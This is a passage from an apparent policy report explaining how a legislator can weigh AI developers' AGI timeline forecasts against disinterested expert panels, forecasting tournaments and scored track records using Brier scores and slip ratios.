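Public documents can show the legislator that a chief executive gains from an early date, but not how many years to add to it. She can try to estimate that by finding people with less at stake who have answered the same question. If staff at AI companies expect AGI in 2032 and people elsewhere expect it in 2042, the difference may be bias. It may also have more innocent causes:

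gap = difference in bias + difference in knowledge + difference in how each group understood the question

Only bias justifies a discount. To the extent that the gap comes from knowledge, she should move towards the insiders' date.

### AGI researchers and other AI researchers

An early comparison used public predictions of human-level AI collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. AI Impacts, in *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, sorted the people who had made them into four groups. For each person it noted the first year by which he or she seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. These are the results for predictions made since 2000:

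| Group | Predictions | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The AGI researchers were working on human-level AI, so they presumably had the most to gain if people thought it was feasible. Their median predicted date is 18 years earlier than other AI researchers'. The median for the "others" group is much less reliable because the group has only six people, so one changed prediction could move it by decades. The predictions were also made over a period of at least 12 years, so the groups were not all judging from the same evidence.

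*Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) offers three explanations for the 18-year gap. AGI researchers may have underestimated how long their own projects would take, as most people do. They may have been close enough to the work to see something that other researchers had not heard about. Or people who already expected human-level AI soon may have been more likely to enter the field. Grace found it hard to imagine that this selection had no effect.

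She then considered whether the pattern of dates could show which explanation was right. If AGI researchers were underestimating the work, their dates should look like everyone else's with each wait shortened by the same fraction. If selection explained the difference, their dates should look like the earliest of the other researchers' dates. If they knew more, their dates might span a narrower range or leave out years that informed people could exclude. All three explanations roughly fitted the data, as might be expected with only 13 people in one group and 16 in the other.

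Selection also affects the people who stay out of a field. Suppose that one AI researcher in ten works on AGI, that all of them are equally well informed, and that the ones who happen to expect AGI early choose to work on it. The best estimate is then the average for the whole field. If we treat the two medians as averages, that is

0.1 × 2033 + 0.9 × 2051 ≈ 2049

The AGI researchers' forecasts are 16 years too early, and the other group's are 2 years too late. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes the same point without numbers. It argues that some of the gap comes from excess pessimism among people who stayed out of the field, but that most of the bias should be among the AGI researchers, the smaller group.

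In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (June 2015), AI Impacts also guessed that asking people selected for optimism shifts forecasts by around two decades, and that using voluntary statements instead of surveys shifts them by less than one. The larger figure is about the same as the whole gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. If it applies to them, selection explains the entire gap and none of it comes from AGI researchers knowing more, a possibility that AI Impacts admitted was hard to exclude. A legislator should therefore treat two decades as the most that selection could explain here, not as a measurement.

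Later surveys give some support to the idea that AGI researchers knew more. AI Impacts' medians for published AI researchers have since moved to 2047 and then 2042, closer to the dates AGI researchers gave years earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* also notes that AI researchers' estimates have historically been too pessimistic. The surveys asked different people a different question, so the shift does not prove that the AGI researchers were right, but it is hard to explain if their early dates came from bias alone.

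### The misread spreadsheet

Anyone who wants to dismiss expert forecasts altogether can cite *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). The paper analysed 95 timeline predictions from the MIRI collection, 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. It found that the two sets looked almost identical and concluded that experts added nothing.

AI Impacts found no column in the public spreadsheet that divided people into experts and non-experts. The spreadsheet did have a column for predictions that relied on "expert authority", one of eight labels for how a person had arrived at a date, and exactly 62 predictions had that label. The label seems to have meant either that an expert had given a date without reasons or that a layperson had relied on experts. An expert who explained his reasoning therefore counted as a non-expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks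 were in both groups because each had made several predictions in different ways. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was a mistake.

Armstrong then redid the comparison using AI Impacts' four groups, and this time the groups' predictions differed. AGI researchers placed human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead in 54 percent of their predictions, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for people outside AI and futurism. Half of that last group's predictions placed it more than 75 years ahead, compared with 8 percent of the AGI researchers'. Armstrong acknowledged that the data were very sparse.

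Much of the 2012 paper does not depend on the faulty column. Predictions often differed by 50 years, so many of them must be badly wrong whoever made them. Armstrong and Sotala also drew on psychological research showing that experts judge best when they get quick feedback, which people who forecast human-level AI almost never get.

Some people suspect that researchers have a personal interest in their forecasts, and predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala also tested for this and found little support. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

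There was more evidence for another suspicion, that researchers predict dates far enough ahead that they may retire before anyone can prove them wrong. Of the 95 predictions, 34 were for 16 to 25 years ahead. AI Impacts accepted that there was a weak tendency of this kind but saw little evidence that bias caused it. It certainly doesn't describe today's developers, because someone who says "two years" will have to answer for it while still in the job.

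### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

People who publish predictions have chosen to speak, but a survey can also reach people who would otherwise have kept quiet. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score forecasts, began monthly surveys of a fixed group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts took part in at least one of the first three rounds: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute also surveyed 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

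Experts on the LEAP panel earn $2,000 a year for taking part in every survey, and the institute awards prizes for accuracy. That gives them a reason to say what they believe, which a chief executive speaking publicly may not have. Part of LEAP's money came from Open Philanthropy, which also funded METR and has ties to Anthropic. But most of the panel's forecasts are for much slower progress than Anthropic has predicted, so the funder's connections do not seem to have shortened the panel's timelines.

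The Forecasting Research Institute compared four kinds of expert on the 68 forecasts where a higher or lower number clearly meant faster AI progress. With six pairs of groups, that made 408 comparisons, and 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the threshold the institute used. The excess may not reflect real disagreement, because the same people answered related questions, and the institute concluded that the groups largely expect similar futures. This counts against the common belief that people who work in AI exaggerate its progress and that economists underrate it.

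The comparison is weaker evidence about the companies in the September debate, because only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 had all expected AGI in 2032 and the other 56 in 2050, the industry median would still have been 2050.

Employees of the leading AI companies were also less willing to take part. They made up 18 percent of the people the institute invited but only 8 percent of those who answered the first survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, made up 14 percent of those invited and 28 percent of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the first group's answers and less to the second's, and the results barely changed. But weighting can't correct for differences within a group between people who answer and people who don't. If the busiest engineers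 at Anthropic expect AGI soonest and have no time for surveys, giving more weight to their colleagues' answers won't reveal that.

AI Impacts reported that computer scientists' views differed little from those of other academics in an older survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. LEAP also found only a small gap between the groups it compared, and in both cases someone else chose whom to ask. In MIRI's collection of public statements, the gap ran to decades. The groups were not the same across these sources, so this is only suggestive, but the decision to speak in public may matter more than AI Impacts guessed.

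### Company leaders against the panel

The heads of AI companies do stand out, forecasting much faster change than the median expert on the panel. Murphy and colleagues quote Amodei's January 2025 forecast that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and Hassabis's August 2025 statement that AGI might be five to ten years away. In May 2025, Amodei also said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow between January 2025 and the end of 2030, though by 2 percent rather than the 6.8 percent that the recent trend would give.

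Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that these forecasts address different questions. Amodei said what "could" happen, while the panel's figure is a median. A quarter of the experts expected white-collar jobs to fall by 4 percent or more, and some of them may have agreed with Amodei. The institute also chose its handful of leaders because they had made aggressive predictions. The four most aggressive economists would also have looked very different from the median.

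One of the institute's main pieces of evidence for the contrast also turned out to be faulty. It had described three scenarios for 2030 and reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of the "rapid" one, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. In fact the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. The pseudonymous critic titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why the answers can differ. Suppose, to adapt one of titotal's examples, that an expert gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. She thinks 90 percent of the panel would recognise it if it happened, and 20 percent would claim to see it even if it hadn't. The share of the panel she should expect to choose "rapid" is

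0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

An answer of 36 percent would therefore have overstated her belief by 13 points. Nobody knows how many panellists answered the question as written, and at least one superforecaster has said he misread it. A commenter on titotal's post separately objected that even the "slow" scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, which left panellists who expected less progress without a matching option.

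The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23 percent of the panel to choose "rapid". It defended the question by arguing that it can score a forecast of the panel's verdict but not a private opinion about whether progress was rapid. It also argued that its main findings did not depend on this question, and titotal agreed that the error didn't invalidate the rest of the report. A legislator who finds the 23 percent figure in an old briefing should ignore it.

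The panel's AGI forecasts make a better comparison. In April and May 2026 the institute asked for the probability that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it does. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance of such agreement. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, and their median year was 2047.

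These dates assume that the panel agrees before 2100. Multiplying the probabilities by 80 percent gives a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050, and 50 percent by about 2057. The calculation is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

Even with these caveats, Amodei's date of 2026 or 2027 is more than 20 years earlier than the panel's. If inside information explained the gap, his employees should have most of that information too, and industry staff should forecast earlier dates than academics. LEAP found no sign that they do. Too few employees of the leading companies took part for this result to be conclusive, but it makes an explanation based on the leaders' position, or on the kind of person who ends up running an AI company, somewhat more likely.

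The superforecasters come from many fields and earned their status by forecasting geopolitics, so most of them probably have little at stake in AI. In the 2025 surveys they usually agreed with the experts, and where they differed they mostly expected less progress. But by spring 2026 they expected AGI to arrive three years earlier than the experts did. They also thought AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. If having a stake in AI pushed the experts towards early dates, the superforecasters should have given later dates than the experts.

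### From a gap to a discount

The gap between interested and disinterested forecasters is best treated as an upper limit on the discount. A legislator who moved a developer's date all the way to the median of a disinterested panel would be assuming that the developer knows nothing the panel doesn't, and that the panel has no bias of its own. Both are unlikely, so she should normally move the date only part of the way. If disinterested forecasters later move towards developers' dates as the evidence becomes public, this suggests that developers' knowledge explained part of the gap, and she should reduce the discount.

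She also needs to decide whether to correct a forecast by adding a fixed number of years or by multiplying the predicted wait. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be two years away. Adding the 18 years that separated AGI researchers from other AI researchers would move his date from 2028 to 2046. But those researchers were predicting events decades ahead. If we assume that a typical prediction in the collection dates from 2006, AGI researchers expected to wait 27 years and other AI researchers 45, or 1.67 times as long. Multiplying Amodei's two years by 1.67 gives a date in the spring of 2029. The two corrections differ by 17 years, and no evidence shows which is right. Adding two decades to a developer's forecast assumes that the developer's bias stays the same size however near the predicted date is.

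A gap between groups is also a poor guide to any one member. Grace found that about 85 percent of the AGI researchers in MIRI's collection were more optimistic than the median AI researcher, so about 15 percent were not.

The panel is just as useful for checking claims that suit opponents of regulation. A trade association that told the committee AGI was centuries away would contradict the median expert, who gives AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100.

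None of this helps the legislator decide how far to discount Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents could seize the internet within 6 to 12 months. LEAP's AGI question concerns a different event, since a swarm might do great damage without matching professionals in every occupation. She therefore can't use 2050 as a disinterested estimate to compare with his claim.

She could ask for one, however. LEAP surveys its panel every month and accepts suggested questions, and its usual rate is about $167 per expert per survey. The committee could have the institute put her restated version of the warning to superforecasters, to security engineers who own no AI shares, and, anonymously, to employees of the AI companies. The employees' answers would be the most informative, because employees know much of what Amodei knows but would have less reason to say it for effect. If they thought the swarm far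 less likely than he did, she would have good reason to discount his warning heavily.

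## Scoring past predictions

To learn who tends to be right, a legislator has to check earlier predictions against events, because comparing a speaker with other forecasters shows only where they disagree. Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a novice can get. Some of that evidence now exists for AI, because many forecasts made since 2021 have reached their target dates.

### The procedure

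Her staff should first collect every dated prediction the speaker made within a fixed period and set of sources, such as all his essays, testimony and long interviews since 2023. A complete list matters because people mostly remember the spectacular failures, and an opponent's briefing will contain only those. Before anyone looks up what happened, the staff should write down what would make each prediction true. Someone who already knows the outcome can nearly always find a reading of the prediction that fits it, so ideally one person writes the tests and another applies them.

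When a prediction has a probability and a yes-or-no outcome, the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

The Brier score is the average of (p − o)² across a forecaster's predictions, where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

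Suppose a developer gives each of three events a 90 percent chance and a sceptic gives each 20 percent. If one happens, the developer scores (0.01 + 0.81 + 0.81) / 3 = 0.54 and the sceptic scores (0.64 + 0.04 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.24. If two happen, the developer scores 0.28 and the sceptic 0.44. One event reverses the ranking, so three predictions are far too few to judge anyone by.

The Brier score treats a prediction that comes true a month late like one that never comes true. For dates, a ratio is more informative:

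slip ratio = actual wait / predicted wait

If a speaker predicted six months and the event took 15, the ratio of actual to predicted time is 2.5. If the event still hasn't happened, the time elapsed so far gives a minimum for the ratio. Staff should keep these unfinished cases in the record, because leaving them out would remove the speaker's worst predictions.

The last step is to compare the speaker's past predictions with those of a simple rule, such as "the trend continues". A forecaster who can't beat that rule adds no information beyond it. The staff must decide in advance what kind of trend they mean. If a test score rises from 2 to 4 percent in a year, a straight line leads to 12 percent four years later, while yearly doubling leads to 64 percent. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) lists a confusion of this kind among the reasons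 his own forecasts were too slow.

### Amodei, Musk and Altman

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that within three to six months AI would be writing 90 percent of the code. *2025 in AI predictions*, the latest in a yearly series that grades forecasts, called this false "in the relevant sense" and added that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. The grade depends on whether he meant all the world's code or only the code at companies like his own, and on how one measures AI's share of it. If AI writes 90 percent of the lines while engineers decide what to build and fix the hardest parts, AI has done much less than 90 percent of the work. The quotation in the review also has a gap in the middle, so a committee should read the full transcript before grading him.

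In June 2026, 15 months after the prediction, Amodei wrote that models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. If "most" meant less than 90 percent, the prediction was still unfulfilled even on this favourable reading, and its slip ratio against his later deadline was already above 2.5.

Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025. The review graded this mostly false, though it noted that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to judge. In 2025 he said that superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and, if not, would come "next year for sure", which means by 31 December 2026. If we read "probably" as 70 percent and "for sure" as 99 percent, the first prediction has a Brier score of 0.49, and the second will have one of 0.98 if it fails. Since Musk grew more confident as he moved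 the date back, he should be able to name the evidence that persuaded him.

Altman's prediction that AGI will probably arrive during Trump's term can't be graded before January 2029, unless everyone agrees sooner that it has come true. Another of his predictions would be easier to check. When the economist Tyler Cowen suggested that two or three people with AI would be running billion-dollar companies in about two and a half years, Altman agreed and thought AI could do it sooner, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

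Anthropic's official prediction has an earlier deadline than either of these. The company expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. It also expected such systems to use any digital interface a person can and to work through complex tasks for days or weeks. Redwood Research restated the prediction in a form that could be proved wrong, and thought it unlikely to come true.

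Predictions from people inside the companies aren't always too early. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, said in 2025 that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. METR's 50 percent time horizon had reached about 12 hours by February 2026. At 80 percent reliability, however, the longest horizon Naam reports for early 2026 is 4 hours. A horizon also measures how long a task takes a person, while Schrittwieser's literal prediction was about how long a model could work. A grader who chose the test after seeing these figures could therefore decide whether his prediction passed.

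The closest precedent for Amodei's warning about a swarm comes from Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. In 2025 he wrote that AI capable of causing billions in damage or hundreds of deaths would apparently arrive that year. The review graded this "likely false" because it found no strong indication that such AI had arrived. But Brundage was predicting a capability, and the absence of a disaster doesn't prove that no system could have caused one. During 2025, OpenAI raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high. Under its definition, a high rating meant a model could meaningfully help someone with basic training create such a threat. "Partly true" would therefore be a defensible grade. The same dispute will arise over Amodei's warning in September 2027 if nothing has happened by then and nobody has settled beforehand what the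 warning means.

The review graded 12 predictions about 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct, and ten were wholly or mostly false, nine of them because the forecaster had expected too much of AI. The reviewer cautioned that the year's collection was a convenience sample and that people who make notable short-range predictions are more likely to expect a lot. Marking predictions true or false also discards how confident the forecaster was. One forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, during 2025. He was wrong, but his Brier score was 0.36, much better than the 1 he would have received had he been certain.

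### Sceptics' predictions

Sceptics are harder to score because they name fewer dates. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, is an exception. He made the only fully correct prediction among those 12, that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four tasks from a list he and Brundage had agreed on.

Marcus did worse on mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted rapid progress in the field, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and hundreds of other open problems by October. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the Millennium proof, and doing so could take several years. If even a modest share of the other results hold up, "pure fantasy" was a bad forecast, though it is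 hard to say how bad because Marcus gave no probability.

AI researchers were much further off. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, their median forecast was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. If the September proof is correct, a wait they predicted would last more than 29 years lasted less than two, a slip ratio of about 0.06. No developer's graded prediction has missed by as large a factor in the other direction, although Musk's may yet do so. Todd did no better than the researchers, giving only a 7 percent chance that it would happen by December 2027.

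### Tournaments and panels

An individual's track record depends heavily on which of their statements someone chose to collect. Organised forecasting avoids this problem because organisers set the questions and deadlines in advance and score every answer.

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran an early forecasting contest in 2021. The forecasters expected the best model to solve 12.7 percent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The actual score was so high that they had given it very little probability. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind missed by the widest margins and were still too low in the second year, by which time machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum*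 instead reports that experts underestimated progress more than forecasters did, but both reviews describe large underestimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and rewarded them both for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Four of these concerned AI, and the institute published the average probability that each group had given to what actually happened, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

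| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' probabilities give a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts' give 0.58. Both are much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50 percent every time. But four results is a small sample, and they were not independent, because the same improvements in language models led to all of them.

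The experts' AI forecasts may have been more accurate than the superforecasters' because people generally expect a lot from the technology they work on, rather than because the experts knew more about AI. Experts also expected more progress on the tournament's climate questions, but there the superforecasters were closer. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, experts expected $3.50, and the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes a year, experts expected 0.60 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Such optimism would be a reason to discount experts' forecasts in an average field, but doing so would have misled a regulator about AI.

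Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule. A committee that can't afford a panel of forecasters can therefore get some of the benefit by asking an analyst to extend the relevant trend.

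An earlier Metaculus tournament also included forecasts of things other than test scores. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. When he pooled all the questions, these errors cancelled out and he found no bias. Forecasters can therefore look too cautious or too excitable depending on which questions are scored. Prieto doubted that some of the non-benchmark questions had much to do with AI progress, since one measure of computing power covered supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations.

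### The LiveCodeBench Pro miss

In late 2025 LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed on 20 December, about five years earlier than predicted.

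The experts' forecast was too low, but the miss is smaller than it sounds. One reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Several earlier models had solved one problem each, and between them they had solved three. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, so the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems. The question also counts the best score by any model, so a lucky run can raise the result. However, Todd gives 53 percent for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems, about six more than the experts forecast. Luck might explain one or two of those six, but it is unlikely to explain them all.

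### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Most of the forecasters in these exercises had no particular reason to want fast progress. The 421 people who answered a survey about 2025 were different. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would turn out extremely badly. In outlook they resembled the campaigners who testify to committees. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed their median forecasts together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

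| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 is an expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
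| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Over one year, these forecasters' predictions of benchmark progress were too high on one test, too low on two, and almost exactly right on two, so overall they did not exaggerate it. They expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached, which goes against the common belief that enthusiasts overrate AI's commercial value. They started from a revenue figure that was several months old, but Epoch AI calculated that even an up-to-date figure and the fastest growth that many of them assumed would have given only $19.2 billion. But they greatly overestimated public concern about AI, perhaps because they were worried about it themselves.

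Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87 percent of the ranges did, so people had been slightly too cautious. For revenue, only 58 percent did. A committee can ask a witness for such ranges to help judge whether he recognizes how uncertain his predictions are.

### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 is the most specific forecast by an interested party. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with events and calculated a pace for each, where 100 percent means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted. Their overall figure was about 65 percent, which they later raised to about 75 percent.

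The score depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly as forecast. When Lifland and Kokotajlo weighted all 15 equally, the mean was 75 percent and the median 84 percent. They preferred to average by category so that computing power would not dominate, and they reported that result even though it was less flattering. They deserve credit for this, but they were still scoring their own predictions.

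The individual grades differ widely. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. METR's 80 percent time horizons grew at 104 percent of the pace in a central run of the authors' model, but at 66 percent of the pace in the faulty graph they had circulated. The grade for how much AI speeds up research was very low, mostly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of the initial speedup. The AI Futures Project thought this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh.

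Outsiders reached different verdicts. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) checked the scenario after three and a half months, when only 13 percent of the time to its fully self-improving AI had passed. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that essentially every prediction for August had come true by the end of September. By that measure, events had taken six months to cover five months of the scenario, a pace of about 83 percent, although the writer conceded that these predictions were the easiest to verify.

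The difference between 65 and 75 percent matters for policy. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Dividing the time since April 2025 by 0.65 moves that period to between about December 2027 and July 2029, and dividing by 0.75 moves it to between August 2027 and December 2028. Both calculations assume a constant pace, which the authors did not expect.

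By November 2026 the dispute had grown beyond ten percentage points. Lifland and colleagues wrote that if METR's estimate for Anthropic was right, AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario depicted for five months later. That same month, Naam calculated that the original scenario overstated, by a factor of more than 100, the length of the tasks AI could complete in real work. By his calculation, AI at OpenAI succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of up to about 16 minutes, and AI at Google on tasks of up to about 9 minutes.

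Both could be right, if AI speeds up research mainly by doing many short tasks. But AI 2027 predicted that the speedup would come with the ability to do long tasks, so in that case it would have predicted the speedup correctly but misidentified its cause. Naam's figure comes from actual work but depends on his adjustments for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The five-month lead depends on METR's uncertain estimate and on the forecasters' own interpretation of it. A legislator should ask anyone who calls AI 2027 vindicated or refuted which measure they used.

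### Whether leaders run early and outsiders late

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and mostly only company leaders overestimated it. He estimated that when a leader said "six months", listeners should have expected six to 18 months, a slip ratio between 1 and 3. Amodei's prediction about code is consistent with that estimate so far.

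Todd had a reason to find that the chief executives' hype was nearly right. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing that hype. But readers can check his figures, and many of them show that his own forecasts were wrong. For example, he had predicted 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94 percent by September.

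The larger problem is that the groups made different kinds of claims. Leaders mostly predicted broad abilities, such as writing 90 percent of the code, while tournament forecasters predicted benchmark scores. The leaders' predictions could look too early and the forecasters' too late simply because benchmark scores rise before AI takes over real work.

We can test this by looking at people who made both kinds of forecast. The 421 survey respondents were roughly right about benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. The Metaculus forecasters' dates were too late for benchmarks and too early for computing power and papers. Superforecasters' dates were too late for both benchmarks and revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that the two passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected little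 effect on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. An enthusiast wrongly predicted in 2025 that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.

The kind of claim therefore seems to matter about as much as the kind of speaker. Forecasts of test scores and sales have tended to give dates that were too late, while forecasts that AI would match people or take over their work have tended to give dates that were too early. We can't fully separate the effect of the claim from that of the speaker, because company leaders hardly ever enter forecasting tournaments. If a developer predicts a benchmark score a year ahead, his record and everyone else's give a legislator little reason to assume a later date. She has much better reason to do so if he predicts that AI will do most of a profession's work within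 a year.

Amodei's claim about a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet involves two questions. The first, whether agents will have the hacking skills, is close to a benchmark question, and on Cybench even the people who expected fast progress predicted 62 percent when the result was 82 percent. The second, whether agents will take over the internet, also depends on defenders, computing resources and what the agents try to do, and no scored forecast comes close to covering it.

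### Limits of a short record

Dozens of benchmark forecasts have been too low, but together they may provide little more evidence than a single forecast would. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend continued. Anyone who made the same reasonable guess about twenty benchmarks would have been too low on nearly all of them. If progress slows in 2027, the forecasters with the best records now could be too high just as consistently.

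Scores are also harder to trust when speakers grade themselves. The State of AI Report, an annual review that makes predictions for the year ahead, has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It leaves the original wording unchanged, publishes a reason for every verdict and advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. Some of the full hits also look generous. For example, the report counted $450 million raised by Anthropic as fulfilling a prediction that dedicated AI alignment organisations would receive more than $100 million, although Anthropic mainly builds and sells models. A hit rate of 48 percent is also hard to interpret without probabilities, because it would be excellent for predictions of unlikely events and poor for predictions of likely ones.

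Accuracy on short-range questions may not carry over to the questions a legislator cares about most. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-range risks. In the survey about 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as those who expected such machines later. A committee therefore can't assume that the people who best predicted recent test scores also have the best views on extinction.

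Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third among the 421 respondents. But her influential long-range model assumed that algorithms improve by 30 percent a year, when the real figure was about 200 percent, according to a Scott Alexander retrospective quoted in a comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's post. Over five years, the assumed rate makes algorithms about 4 times better, and the real rate makes them 243 times better. A forecaster with good judgement about the next year can still get a long-range forecast badly wrong because of one input.

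Predictions of rare disasters are even harder to score. Suppose a campaigner gives each year a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe and an official puts the chance at zero. After ten years without one, the campaigner's Brier score is 0.0025 and the official's is 0, a negligible difference. Even if the campaigner's estimate were exactly right, ten such years would be 60 percent likely. Past scores therefore can't settle the dispute until the catastrophe happens or becomes impossible.

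Past predictions can reveal overconfidence if there are enough of them. Suppose a witness assigns an 80 percent probability to events that really have a 60 percent chance. With ten independent predictions, at least eight would still come true about one time in six, and he would look well calibrated. With 50, the chance of at least 40 coming true is well under 1 percent. No company leader has published close to 50 predictions with probabilities. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a public record of each forecaster's accuracy. A committee could ask witnesses who want its trust to take part.

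## Base rates from other industries and earlier alarms

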